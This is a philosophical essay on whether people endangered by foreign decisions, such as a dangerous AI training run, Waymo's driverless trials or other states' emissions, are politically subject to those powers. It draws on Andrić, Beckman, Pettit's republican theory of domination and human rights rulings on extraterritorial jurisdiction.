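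### Bureaucracia and Lazyland

Andrić's test instead starts from our considered judgements about cases, not from present electorates. In one such case, a country called Bureaucracia has a detailed traffic code. The people of Lazyland admire the code and are too lazy to write their own, so they pass a one-line law giving it legal force in Lazyland. The Bureaucracians then decide to vote on a speed limit that the Lazylanders hate.

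The limit will bind the Lazylanders, so if being legally bound is enough for a say, they should have a vote in Bureaucracia. Andrić thinks they clearly shouldn't, because the Bureaucracians are governing only themselves. The Lazylanders are like a man who has resolved to buy whatever hat his neighbour buys. Even if he would prefer a blue one, he isn't entitled to a say in his neighbour's choice.

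One could object that only Lazyland's own law binds the Lazylanders, and that they consult the foreign code only to find out what that law requires. Andrić answers that any lawyer in Lazyland would call the code binding there, because a valid law makes it so. In a second version, Lazyland also invites Bureaucracian police to patrol its roads and fine speeding drivers. Bureaucracia now both binds and coerces the Lazylanders, but they still seem to have no claim to vote on its speed limit. So the coercion version of the principle fails too.

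Andrić also rejects the version on which people need a vote only where a state's decisions *normally* bind or coerce them. That version might help with the original case, since Bureaucracia's decisions don't normally bind or coerce the Lazylanders. But suppose nobody in Lazyland had agreed to any of this, and the Bureaucracians had simply imposed their traffic code and sent in the police. They would then be governing the Lazylanders on traffic, yet the Lazylanders would be denied a say because the rest of their laws were their own. This matters for the terrorism statute, since hardly any other American law applies to the woman in Nairobi. If Andrić is right, governing her in only one respect doesn't excuse the United States from giving her a say in that respect.

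The two stories differ because in one of them the Bureaucracians, as Andrić puts it, "do not presume to govern the Lazylanders". EU legislators did presume to govern foreign developers, since they named them in Article 2 of the AI Act. A developer chooses to sell in Europe, but it doesn't choose the Act the way the Lazylanders chose the traffic code. The company that starts a training run doesn't presume to govern anybody in Nairobi. If presuming to govern is necessary for subjection, the woman in Nairobi is no more subject to the run than the Lazylanders are to Bureaucracia, though unlike them she never agreed to anything.

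### Beckman's account of authority

Beckman's theory centres on something like this presumption. He holds that democracy is a way of making rules, and that it applies only to bodies that claim a moral right to regulate what people do and whose claim is widely accepted. A legal system claims something, in his sense, through what its courts and other institutions do in its name.

States also have the power to lock people up or ruin them financially. Beckman compares this power to an ice storm, which may keep you at home but which nobody would say you ought to obey. A law, by contrast, is supposed to give people a special sort of reason to act. The philosopher Joseph Raz called such reasons exclusionary because they are meant to rule out acting on certain other reasons. Someone waiting at a red light, for example, is not supposed to weigh the point of stopping against being late for dinner.

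Beckman uses this to argue against the idea that a law against murder binds everyone on earth. Practically every country has such a law. If they all bound the woman in Nairobi, she would be under nearly two hundred prohibitions, each meant to exclude the others. Beckman thinks this is incoherent, but it isn't obviously so, because two rival governments can both claim sole authority over the same town even though at most one of them can be right.

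Beckman's argument about institutions is better. He takes law to be a system of norms together with the institutions that settle which norms are valid and whom they apply to. We can reconstruct a good deal of Roman law, but nobody is subject to it, because no court remains to apply it. He thinks that people beyond the reach of an existing legal system's institutions are likewise not subject to it. In 1998, a Spanish prosecutor brought charges against Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, for what he had done in office, and the British police arrested him in London. But British courts decided whether the Spanish warrant had any force, and the British government eventually let him go because of his health. So whatever Spanish law provided, Pinochet was subject to the authority of the country he was in.

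American courts have imposed large penalties on foreign banks for breaking US sanctions, including about ten billion dollars on the French bank BNP Paribas, and the banks paid. Beckman doesn't think this shows that the banks were subject to American authority. They obeyed out of self-interest, because they wanted to keep doing business in the United States. The EU had made it illegal for European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. Beckman concludes that no state can subject anyone outside its own territory to its authority.

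If so, none of our three cases involves subjection abroad. The terrorism statute doesn't subject the woman in Nairobi, since Kenyan institutions decide whether it has any effect in Kenya. The AI Act doesn't subject the developer as long as it stays in California, even if complying would be wise. The training run doesn't subject anyone in Nairobi either, because it involves no claim on anyone there.

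This seems to go too far. Beckman accepts that an American who lives in America but owns a house in New Zealand isn't subject to New Zealand's property tax law. Yet the house is in New Zealand, and the courts there can settle what she owes on it. It would be more natural to say she is subject to New Zealand law regarding the house, and the developer is subject to the AI Act regarding what it sells in Europe. The terrorism statute is a weaker case, because the woman has nothing American institutions can act on unless she travels or another country hands her over. But revising Beckman's view this way doesn't help her with the training run.

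### Whether power without law can subject people

On the legal-authority reading, a legal system subjects a person if and only if it claims the right to decide what she must do. To determine this, Goodin looks mainly at the wording of the law, while Beckman looks at what institutions can uphold. On the factual-power reading, subjection depends only on whether somebody in fact holds enough power over her.

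The best argument for the legal-authority reading is that people can both make and obey a rule. If a law forbids the woman in Nairobi to send money to terrorists, she can ask who gave the lawmakers that right. A vote would be a good answer, because she would then be one of the lawmakers. A vote on the training run might also be well worth having, because she could use it to reduce the danger. But it wouldn't turn obedience into self-government, because she wasn't obeying anyone.

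The reading also explains why people affected by foreign decisions often seem to have no claim to a vote on them. In one of Beckman's examples, a country improves safety at work, which makes its exports more expensive for foreign customers, but the country has hardly governed those customers. Beckman calls a decision private if it claims no authority over what other people do, even if it affects them. By this definition, a company's decision to start a training run that might kill a billion people is private. That doesn't mean the company may do as it likes. Deciding who belongs in the demos doesn't settle whose interests the demos should protect, and Californians might have a duty to forbid the run for the sake of people who can't vote in California.

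Gosseries, in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, raises a similar question about people who don't exist yet. If government *by* the people is required only where there is government *of* the people, we need to know whether we can govern future generations. A constitution that is very hard to amend might govern them, while a leaking store of nuclear waste would harm them, perhaps much more seriously, without anyone telling them to do anything.

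On the other side, the best argument for the factual-power reading is that law restrains power as well as exercising it. The woman can find out what the terrorism statute forbids and avoid doing it, and if someone wrongly accuses her, a court must at least hear the case. Nothing she could learn would let her avoid exposure to the training run, and no court has to hear her before it starts. It would be odd if removing these protections also removed her claim to a say. If it did, a government could avoid owing foreigners a vote by attacking them with drones instead of making laws for them.

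The same difficulty is clearer in the case of tyranny. Beckman holds that a regime with no pretence of legitimacy has only force, not authority, and that his principle therefore gives its victims no claim to democratic inclusion. He recognises that this invites what critics call the naked tyranny objection, which is a strong one. People who live under a brutal dictator seem to be ruled if anyone is, and it would be perverse to tell them that they had a better claim to vote when the dictator still ruled through laws. The European Court of Human Rights also considers control as well as legal claims when it decides whether a state has duties to people abroad.

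So subjection probably doesn't require law. But the example of the tyrant supports the claim that the woman in Nairobi is subjected less than it appears to. Even without law, and even if nobody accepts his right to rule, a tyrant directs people by force. He gives orders, and people arrange their lives around what he wants from them. The AI company doesn't direct the woman, so the factual-power reading allows that she is subjected but doesn't settle whether she is.

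### Laws that permit the danger

Someone who thinks that subjection requires law could try to find that law in the permission for the training run. Beckman quotes Raz's remark that "actions are regulated by a norm even if it is merely permitted by it", so if Californian law allows the run, it regulates the run. Permitting something also has a legal effect on other people. In the standard analysis, from the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, my being at liberty to do something towards you is the same thing as your having no claim that I not do it. By permitting the run, then, the law leaves the woman with no claim to stop it, and she is subject to the law in that respect even though it gives her no duties.

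But this would make everyone subject to nearly every legal system. Californian law also permits people to bake bread, which leaves the woman in Nairobi with no claim to stop them, and Kenyan law likewise leaves Californians with no claim to stop bakers in Nairobi. If we say that the training run is different because it might kill her, we are relying on the danger, since the legal relation is the same in both cases. She would also have no claim under Californian law if there were no Californian law, so it is hard to see the missing claim as something the law has done to her.

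The argument works better where a law takes a claim away. Suppose foreigners could sue AI developers in California for endangering them, and the legislature then gave developers immunity. The woman would have lost her right to sue through an act of lawmakers she didn't elect. Even someone who insists that subjection requires law might accept that this subjects her to their authority, although the immunity law doesn't tell her to do anything. Beckman probably couldn't accept this, because he holds that authority is always authority over conduct. But on this basis she could demand only a say in the immunity law. If the legislature repealed it, she could sue again, but the run could still go ahead.

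The Kenyan parliament could also ban dangerous training runs anywhere in the world. The woman would have had a say in that law through her own representatives, and the American effects doctrine, under which the United States regulates conduct abroad that has effects on its own territory, is a precedent of sorts. American courts could ignore the ban, just as British courts could have ignored the Spanish warrant. American law would then refuse effect to a claim that her own country had given her, which goes further than leaving her without a claim. But every state does this to foreign laws it doesn't accept, and Kenya could treat an American ban on Kenyan bakeries in the same way. The refusal is much worse for her in the case of the training run, but again only because of what the run might do.

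Europeans are exposed to the same training run, and most of them can't vote in California either, but the EU's AI Act gives them some control over developers there. The Act works because developers want to sell in Europe and the European Commission can fine them for breaking the rules. Kenya could pass the same law, but a company with few customers in Kenya could stop selling there and continue training.

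## Driverless car trials in Arizona and domination by imposed risk

People can resent being in someone's power even when nobody gives them orders, and an AI company gives none to the woman in Nairobi. In 2018, Waymo was testing self-driving cars on the streets of Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona. Some residents threw rocks at the cars, slashed their tyres and waved guns at them. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His father, Mr O'Polka, didn't want to be the company's "real-world mistake", and Mr O'Polka's wife complained that nobody had asked "if we wanted to be part of their beta test", meaning a public trial of an unfinished product.

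Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, use this case to explain why imposing a risk on someone can be wrong even if no harm follows. The cars hurt none of the protesters, though an experimental self-driving car killed a woman in nearby Tempe. Maheshwari and Nyholm write that the Chandler experiment eventually stopped. Waymo stayed in the area, however. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo's cars were using freeways in five places, including Phoenix, until November 2026.

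The O'Polkas, like the woman in Nairobi, objected both to the danger and to not having been asked, but unlike her, they could vote in elections for the government that allowed the danger.

### The kind master

The republican theory of freedom is named after the Roman republic, not the American party. Its standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought of freedom as having open doors, and by that measure the slave has a good deal of freedom. But the master could shut any of the doors tomorrow. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit argues that a free person needs open doors and also no doorkeeper, meaning no one with the power to shut them. The slave does not meet the second condition, because he does as he wishes only with his master's permission.

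Philip Pettit, the best-known defender of the theory, says that someone dominates you in a choice if they can interfere in it more or less at will. They might interfere by removing one of your options, replacing it with a worse one, deceiving you about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Interference doesn't dominate you if you control it. For example, a friend who hides your car keys when you have been drinking interferes with you, but she doesn't dominate you if you asked her to do it.

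Maheshwari and Nyholm take two conditions for uncontrolled power from Pettit's earlier work. The powerful party can interfere *at will* if it can do so on a whim, without independent justification. It can interfere *with impunity* if it would suffer no significant penalty and wouldn't have to justify itself to its victims or anyone else. A policeman who needs a warrant can't search your house at will, and if a court would punish him for an illegal search, he can't do it with impunity.

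Maheshwari and Nyholm think that the Chandler trials met both conditions to some extent. Companies had moved their tests from California to Arizona, which had looser rules and didn't require certain safety licences. No procedure required anyone to consult the residents. State officials and the companies made the decisions, and the technical and legal complexity made them hard for an ordinary person to challenge. But "with impunity" is rather strong. If a car had hit the boy, his parents could presumably have sued, and Arizona's voters could have replaced the officials. The O'Polkas were dominated only to a degree, which the theory allows for.

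### The Domination Account

To impose a risk on someone is to create or raise the chance that something bad happens to them. On what Maheshwari and Nyholm call the Domination Account, this is dominating when it makes the person's safety depend on whoever imposes the risk, or when it exercises uncontrolled power over which safe options the person has.

- **Power difference.** Waymo could endanger the O'Polkas' son, and they had no similar power over Waymo, unless they were willing to risk prison as some of their neighbours did.
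- **Dependency.** The person can't get out of the relationship without paying a high price. A learner depends on her swimming coach but can easily find another one. A cleaner whose employer sends her into rooms used by infected people may have to choose between the risk and her job.
- **Arbitrariness.** The people exposed don't control how the power is used. This comes in degrees, depending on how many of their options it reaches, how much those options matter, and how reliable and accessible their safeguards are.

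A power difference isn't strictly necessary for domination. Two drunk drivers speeding towards each other each have power over the other's life, and Maheshwari and Nyholm count this as domination between equals. The risk doesn't have to be repeated either, since a terrorist can dominate people by endangering them once. But someone who chooses a risk for herself isn't dominated by it.

The account builds on earlier ones, including that of the philosopher John Oberdiek, who holds that imposing a risk on someone amounts to claiming authority over her life, specifically over the range of options that makes her life autonomous. He compares it to laying death traps in her path, which leave her with fewer safe ways to go even if she never steps on one. This does not show that endangering someone subjects her in Beckman's sense, which requires an authority that claims people ought to obey it. Oberdiek's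 reckless driver makes no such claim on the pedestrian, and merely treats a decision about her life as his to make.

Oberdiek holds that someone who imposes a risk wrongly presumes to have an authority he lacks. Maheshwari and Nyholm object that the companies in Arizona did have the power they used, because the state had given it to them. So we need to explain why it was objectionable for them to have that power, and the republican answer is that the people exposed to it had no control over it.

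Ferretti's view has a different gap, because it considers how much a risk reduces someone's options but not who can change those options. This affects what the victims are owed. Ferretti suggests compensating them with new options. If Waymo had built a playground in Chandler, the children would have had somewhere safer to play, but the company could still have doubled the number of cars the following week. Republicans would find this inadequate because they want people to keep their options even if someone else changes their mind.

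This is also why the account covers what philosophers call pure risks, which never turn into harm. Suppose a friend plays Russian roulette on you while you are asleep, the gun doesn't fire, and you never find out. You have lost nothing you would notice, but for a moment your survival depended on what he felt like doing. The domination consisted in that dependence, so he dominated you even though the gun didn't fire.

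The kind master does even less than the friend, who picks up the gun. If the master's power is enough for domination, a company that could start a dangerous training run next week already dominates the people it would endanger, even if it has just cancelled one. This would explain why the Nairobi woman's complaint about having no voice could still be valid under a perfect safety programme.

### Contestation and the California freeway ban

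The republican remedy for domination is to put power under the control of the people exposed to it. A kinder master isn't enough, because the slave would still depend on his kindness. Part of that control is contestation, which means having effective ways to challenge a use of power and get it reviewed or stopped. Pettit has in mind challenges in the courts, in the media and on the streets, alongside elections and constitutional limits on officials. People who lose a challenge should still have reason to think they were unlucky, rather than that someone rigged the decision against them or ignored their interests. Maheshwari and Nyholm likewise suggest giving people a role in decisions about the risks they face, so that they can object, make their own proposals and hold somebody to account.

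California used such a power against Waymo in November 2026. Three of the company's cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo pointed out that the incidents at the construction site involved no collisions or injuries. The restriction also covers driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it stays in place until the company fixes the problems.

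So Waymo can't impose risks with impunity on California's freeways, because an agency can stop its cars, and did so before anyone was hurt. Other drivers got this protection without a vote on Waymo's plans. But for republicans, the agency helps only if the people the cars endangered have some hold over it. Californians have at least a little, since they elect the governor it answers to, and a driver's video of the car trying to pass the officers had spread widely online.

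Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere, including Phoenix, although California's order covered only California, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. For the time being, this made drivers in Phoenix as safe from Waymo's cars on the freeway as drivers in Los Angeles. But Waymo needs the state's agreement to return to California's freeways, while the California order doesn't stop it from returning to Phoenix's whenever it likes. Unless Arizona has its own check, the safety of drivers in Phoenix depends on the company's good sense, much as the slave's comfort depends on a kind master.

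### Moving the company, removing the regulator and raising the stakes

The Chandler case differs from the Nairobi woman's in several ways, and we can change them one at a time.

Suppose the company testing cars in Chandler were Chinese. The O'Polkas would lose any influence they had, as American voters, over the government that supervises its headquarters. But the cars would still be on Arizona's roads, where Arizona could impound them. A company's nationality makes little difference as long as the danger depends on something the victims' own government can seize. Kenyan officials, however, can't switch off a data centre in California, and the O'Polkas would be in a similar position if a machine in China could endanger them without being brought to Arizona.

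If the same cars were in Chandler but Arizona had no regulators or courts, the company could put another thousand on the road whenever it liked, and nobody could punish it or make it explain itself. Even if it were very careful, it would have power at will and with impunity in the full sense.

Suppose the Chinese government then makes the company follow strict safety rules abroad. The company no longer acts with impunity, and Chandler's children are safer. But the O'Polkas now depend on foreign officials who could relax the rules at any time and don't have to listen to them. This case separates two republican conditions for domination, impunity and lack of control. If domination requires impunity, a penalty from anyone reduces it, but if it requires only that the people exposed lack control, only a check they have some control over will end it.

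The example of the slave supports the control version. A law against cruelty, passed by a parliament of slave owners, would improve his life without freeing him. Similarly, strict Californian rules on training runs would make the woman in Nairobi safer and limit what the company could do to her, but she would then depend on California's legislators, who could repeal the rules without asking her.

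Finally, suppose that the worst the cars could do was to kill everyone on earth. The O'Polkas could have kept their son indoors or moved to another town, though either would have been a burden, but nobody can move away from this risk. People would also have to contest it much earlier. California could wait until three cars had driven into a construction site, because it could learn from the mistake and correct it. After a catastrophe, nobody would be left to hold a hearing, to sue or to compensate. The company's staff would be in danger too, which would give them a strong reason to be careful, but the O'Polkas would still have no control over the risk.

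A more severe risk makes domination worse, but it doesn't create domination by itself. If the people at risk had real control over whether the cars ran, they would be in terrible danger without being dominated. A company that answers to nobody may dominate people even if the worst it can do is dent their cars, though that domination would matter much less.

### Whether everyone dominates everyone

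Ordinary drivers endanger one another every day without asking permission, as do people who throw frisbees in a park. If imposing a risk at your own discretion counts as domination, it seems that we all dominate each other constantly, and that the O'Polkas had no special complaint.

Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that everyday risks may involve a little domination, which gives us some reason to object to them, but that the benefits of driving and frisbee usually outweigh it. They think the benefits didn't outweigh it in Chandler, even if the O'Polkas might one day have benefited from driverless cars. This may adequately explain which risks are wrong to impose, but it doesn't help determine who rules whom. If every driver dominates every pedestrian, however slightly, being dominated can't be what entitles people to a democratic say.

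A better reply is that most drivers don't have uncontrolled power. They need licences, they must obey speed limits, and courts can punish them for dangerous driving. Pedestrians have a say in making these rules. A company testing new technology under almost no special rules is less controlled, and so is a drunk driver for as long as he gets away with it.

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny raises a more general objection, that the republican view makes domination inescapable. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, separates two parts of this criticism. Republicans think that any agent, including a group, can dominate you, and that it does so if it could interfere with you, however unlikely this is. But if enough of the people around you got together, they could do almost anything to you. So it seems that they already dominate you, and that a state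 strong enough to protect you from them would too. If the public could control the state, the public would dominate you.

Kolodny prefers to say that we object to being other people's inferiors. On this view, the woman in Nairobi would have trouble showing that she has such a complaint. She can be inferior only to another individual, not to a company, and only if they interact or belong to a common society. She has probably never dealt with anyone who works for the company.

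Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, replies that Kolodny conflates two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you, or merely possible *that* such an agent will come into being. Only the first is domination, while the second is a worry in proportion to how likely it is. Suppose you walk into a café full of hostile racists. They dominate you if each knows the others would back him up in telling you to leave. A crowd of strangers who have never thought of acting together doesn't dominate you, though it might come to do so.

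A group can also have the power to do one thing together but not another. Drivers can avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. Pettit thinks that a democratic public can similarly vote a government out or challenge it in court, but has no ready-made plan for persecuting a particular citizen.

This defence of the public seems too hasty to me, since majorities have sometimes used votes to persecute people. But it works well enough for a company.

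An AI developer with a data centre, a budget and a board can decide at any time to start a training run, so it already has the power to impose risk, unlike a start-up that might build a dangerous model in ten years.

In his reply, Pettit holds that an agent can dominate people only with a power it knows it has, because an agent that doesn't know it can interfere isn't really able to. Several large AI developers meet this condition, since they knew enough about the danger of biological weapons to add safeguards. Oddly, a developer that never checked might not know that it could endanger anybody, and so wouldn't dominate the people it endangered, despite being more reckless than its rivals. Republicans could accept this and criticise the developer for negligence instead, but it is uncomfortable for anyone who wants domination to explain what is wrong with imposing risks.

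### Harm that nobody intends

Waymo didn't want to hit the O'Polkas' son. If interference has to be deliberate, it is hard to see how an accident could be interference, or how the power to cause accidents could be domination.

Pettit requires interference to be knowing, but someone can knowingly interfere without intending harm. On his definition, one way to interfere with a choice is to replace an option with a worse one, for instance by raising the probability that a person who takes it will lose something she cares about. Waymo knowingly put unfinished cars on the street, which made a collision slightly more likely for someone walking to school. The company interfered by choosing to impose that added risk, even though it was trying to avoid a crash. Maheshwari and Nyholm similarly allow that a company can exercise dominating power through negligence.

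So on this definition, the people who run an AI company can interfere with others by choosing to impose the risk of a catastrophe, even if they can't choose to cause one.

The risk in Chandler was attached to particular options, such as walking to school, so a family could avoid some of it by choosing differently. The risk from a training run, by contrast, is the same whether the woman in Nairobi opens a shop or moves to Mombasa. If it makes every option a little worse, then it replaces every option, even though it doesn't push her towards any of them. A thief who steals a tenth of her savings also makes both plans harder without favouring either, and he has surely interfered with her.

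### From muggers to governments

Even if the company dominates her, it doesn't follow that she is politically subject to it. A mugger who points a gun at you in a park seems to dominate you too, since he can do as he likes with you until someone comes along. But he isn't your government, and nobody thinks his victims should get to vote on what he does. If domination were enough for political subjection, they would have a claim to that vote.

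Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, denies that an ordinary mugger dominates anyone. If the mere ability to interfere is enough for domination, he dominates everybody in the park whom he has noticed and could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't seen him, which seems too broad. If he dominates only the person he is pointing the gun at, then domination is the same as interference, and the theory can no longer say that a kind master who never interferes with his slave still dominates him.

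Gädeke's solution is to look at what the power rests on. An ordinary mugger has an opportunistic power, which he loses when a policeman arrives. Suppose instead that a man mugs women in a sexist society, where passers-by don't intervene and the courts blame the victim. His power is robust, because other people's habits and institutions keep it in place. He dominates the women he could rob, but not the men, even if he could overpower them just as easily. On this view, domination always involves third parties whose behaviour supports the dominator, though they may not dominate anyone themselves. Gädeke also thinks that such norms can dominate people when no particular dominator is present, which matters for the race between AI developers.

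Pettit still thinks a mugger dominates his victim, if only briefly. In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Laborde (2024) agrees with Gädeke about places where the rule of law works, because a mugger there can expect punishment and no help from allies. But she adds that powerful states might be able to dominate others abroad without any supporting rules.

An AI company's power looks robust by Gädeke's test, since it doesn't depend on a passing circumstance like an empty park. Property law protects the data centre, the police would remove intruders, and investors and suppliers keep the work going. No institution accountable to people in Kenya can stop the company. Gädeke says that where institutions are missing altogether, their absence itself empowers whoever is strongest, and relations between countries are at least somewhat like that. One could reply that the risk falls on Californians too, and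 that nobody has singled out Kenyans as people it is acceptable to endanger, as the sexist society singles out women. But Californians can vote for legislators who could restrict the company, so the two groups differ in standing even though they face the same danger.

This distinguishes the company from the mugger, but it doesn't make the company a government. Under the old marriage laws, a husband clearly dominated his wife, because courts and neighbours backed his power over her and made it robust. She was owed a change in the law, the right to leave, and a vote in the state that made the law. The marriage itself didn't have to be run by vote. So even robust domination may call for abolishing or restraining a power rather than sharing control of it through a vote.

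In Bauböck's *Democratic inclusion* (2018), the republican theorist Iseult Honohan tries to say when a vote is required, reading the all-subjected principle as a principle about domination. Rainer Bauböck had argued that the principle gives people only protection and a chance to object, which makes them more like editors of their government than its authors. Honohan answers that people who live under a common political authority for a long time come to depend on one another in many ways that the authority has shaped, and face problems that they can solve only together. Unless they govern themselves, they remain subject to somebody else's will, so they need membership as well as protection.

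Honohan thinks people are owed less when their subjection is temporary or partial. A tourist needs the protection of the law but not a vote. Germans under American occupation after the Second World War needed protection and ways to contest what the occupiers did, but not seats in Congress. Foreigners whom migration laws keep out may also be owed protection and ways to contest those laws, and perhaps a new political body above the level of the state.

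The woman in Nairobi falls somewhere in between. Her exposure will last as long as companies go on building such systems, and she can't leave it as a tourist can leave a country. Honohan describes a demos partly as people who share risks, and she shares the risk from AI with everyone alive. But shared risk is only part of that description. The company doesn't settle her property disputes, educate her children or decide what she owes her neighbours, and its power hasn't shaped how she and Californians live together. On Honohan's reading, she seems to have a claim to protection and contestation, and possibly to some institution above both countries, but not to membership in California's demos.

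Honohan starts with people who are already under a political authority, so someone could object that she assumes what we wanted to explain. A power that could end everyone's life might deserve to count as political even if it regulates nothing. But the mugger also has power over life and death, and that doesn't make him a ruler. If the company is different, this must be because its power lasts and institutions support it, but the husband's power had both features too.

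An Arizona agency with the power that California's agency used in November would have given the O'Polkas much of what they were asking for, even without seats on Waymo's board. They could already vote in Arizona, which could have set one up. The woman in Nairobi cannot vote in any state that could set up such an agency for a data centre in California.

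## Greenhouse gas emissions and power over people in other countries

The woman in Nairobi can't vote in the place where the danger to her comes from, and neither can most of the people whom climate change harms. In September 2020, six young people in Portugal, the youngest aged eight, sued Portugal and 32 other European states in an international court over harm from climate change. Forest fires had killed more than a hundred people in Portugal in 2017. The six weren't injured, but ash covered the garden of three of them, and smoke kept one boy out of school for several days. They argued that the states were violating several of their human rights, including the right to life, by allowing greenhouse gas emissions at home, exporting fossil fuels, importing goods whose production causes emissions, and letting companies extract fuel abroad.

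The European Court of Human Rights, in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), dismissed the case without deciding whether any state had violated the applicants' rights. The complaint against Portugal failed because the six applicants hadn't first tried the Portuguese courts. The complaint against the other states failed because the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect only people "within their jurisdiction". Jurisdiction here refers to the people whose rights a state has to secure, not to its power to make laws, according to Verfassungsblog's *States’ Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024). The applicants were within Portugal's jurisdiction because they lived there, but they had to show that they were also within the jurisdiction of each of the other states, such as Germany and Norway.

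### Control over a person's interests

The Court recognises two main ways for a state to have jurisdiction over people abroad. The state can control the area where they live, usually after sending in its army, or its agents can control a particular person, for example by holding her in custody. The Court has also found jurisdiction in some cases of shootings and targeted killings by state agents in other countries.

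The six conceded that none of this covered them. They proposed a new test, control over a person's "Convention interests", the interests the Convention protects. Foreign governments control their countries' emissions, and the emissions worsen the heat and fires that threaten the applicants' lives and health. Those governments have foreseen the effects for decades. Portugal could not protect its residents by acting alone, and the six said they had no other way to hold the other states to account.

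The judges agreed that states have ultimate control over the activities that produce emissions, that the emissions help to harm people "outside the remit of that State's democratic process", and that climate change is an existential problem for humankind. But they held that a state's decision doesn't bring people abroad under its jurisdiction just by affecting them, however gravely. For that, the state must control the people themselves and not just their interests.

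They also worried about how far the new test would reach. Almost anyone in the world harmed by climate change could have claimed to be within the jurisdiction of any European state, and the Convention would have become "a global climate-change treaty". Emissions come from farming, transport, housing and other basic activities rather than from a few dangerous installations, and it is difficult to work out how much each country has contributed to a particular harm abroad.

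An earlier case shows how strict this requirement is. Families had asked France to bring home French women and children from camps in north-eastern Syria. The Court held that France's refusal didn't bring them within its jurisdiction over their treatment in the camps, even though France knew about their situation and had already repatriated other people. France had much more direct power over what happened to those children than it has over the summer heat a teenager in Portugal experiences.

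The Court denied that its ruling left a gap in protection, because every state still answers for its emissions to people on its own territory. This is partly right, because the same gases harm people on both sides of a border, so a Swiss resident who forces Switzerland to cut its emissions also helps the Portuguese. But the Portuguese then depend on the Swiss resident to sue. A Californian's lawsuit against a dangerous training run could also incidentally protect the woman in Nairobi, but the Californian could drop it without asking her.

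A ruling on a treaty can't settle what political subjection is. If a state's agents shoot someone in a foreign street, she may come under that state's jurisdiction, but we wouldn't normally say that the state governs her. Some of the judges' likely motives are also irrelevant. According to Verfassungsblog, they may have feared almost eight billion potential applicants, or worried about what the new test would mean for armed force and cyber-activities. People don't cease to be subject to a power because there are too many of them, even if a court has reason to worry about its workload. The distinction between controlling a person and controlling something that can harm her is more useful.

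### Controlling the source and controlling the victim

An engineer who operates a dam could drown the villagers downstream by opening the gates, but he controls only the water. He has no say in what the villagers grow or whom they marry. A prison guard controls the prisoner herself, including when she eats and whether she may go outside, even though the engineer may well be more dangerous.

For a state to have jurisdiction over people abroad, the European Court of Human Rights generally requires that it control the victim, while the Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepts control over the source of the harm. In *Advisory Opinion OC-23/17 on the Environment and Human Rights* (2017), which Colombia requested, the Inter-American Court concluded that a state can have jurisdiction over people abroad if activities on its own territory harm them. Lawyers had usually taken "effective control"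 to mean control of a person or a territory. ASIL's *Inter-American Court of Human Rights’ Advisory Opinion on the Environment* points out that the court in effect redefined it as control of the harmful activity.

Sixteen children from twelve countries, including Greta Thunberg, then relied on this idea in complaints against Argentina and four other states. One of them, Deborah Adegbile from Lagos, said she now caught malaria several times a year and had repeatedly been in hospital with asthma because of heat-related pollution. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, in *Decision adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol to the Convention* (2021), agreed that children abroad could come under Argentina's jurisdiction, because Argentina controls the source of its emissions through its power to regulate them and enforce the regulations. The Committee also found that the emissions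 contribute to climate change and that Argentina could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

The Committee recognised that a girl in Lagos might have rights against Argentina, but the children still lost because none of them had tried the Argentine courts. They argued that a procedural rule could stop people living abroad from suing there, but Argentina disputed this, and the children gave no example of it happening in such a case.

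Ibrahim (2024), in *Extraterritorial Human Rights and Climate Change at the ECtHR*, thinks that the European Court of Human Rights' approach to extraterritorial cases is too narrow for climate change, since judges have applied it mainly to military action overseas. That seems right if the question is who should answer for the damage. A state that poisons a river has the best chance of stopping the poison, whether or not it has any power over the people who drink the water downstream.

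The woman in Nairobi would have a strong claim under the source test, because American officials can inspect a data centre in California and the government could shut it down. They have no comparable control over her. But even if every court in the world adopted the test, that would show only that the United States has duties to her.

### Duties that do not make anyone a ruler

A man who lets his bath overflow into the flat below wrongs his neighbour, but he doesn't govern her. He should pay for her ceiling, and perhaps he should have warned her that the taps were faulty.

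The Inter-American Court places more demanding duties than this on states, and some of these duties do involve listening. Before allowing an activity that risks significant damage abroad, a state must require an environmental impact study, notify the states that may suffer, and negotiate with them in good faith. It must not authorise the activity during the talks. If the activity harms people abroad, the state's courts must be as open to them as to its own residents. However, the state doesn't need the other states' consent. If negotiations fail, the states have to settle the dispute through diplomacy or the courts.

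If these rules applied to a training run, Kenya would get advance warning and a chance to argue its case, and the woman might get a court hearing. She would have some of the contestation republicans want, but no vote. The judges also treated people harmed across a border as under the state's jurisdiction only for the purpose of holding it responsible for that harm. They didn't suggest that Colombians should help govern a neighbouring country whose pollution reaches them.

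In July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave the United Nations a non-binding opinion on climate change. The judges found unanimously that states must prevent significant harm to the climate and cooperate with one another. *A landmark climate verdict*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, says states owe these duties to the international community as a whole. *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, explains that a state that breaches them may have to stop, promise not to do it again and compensate the states it has injured.

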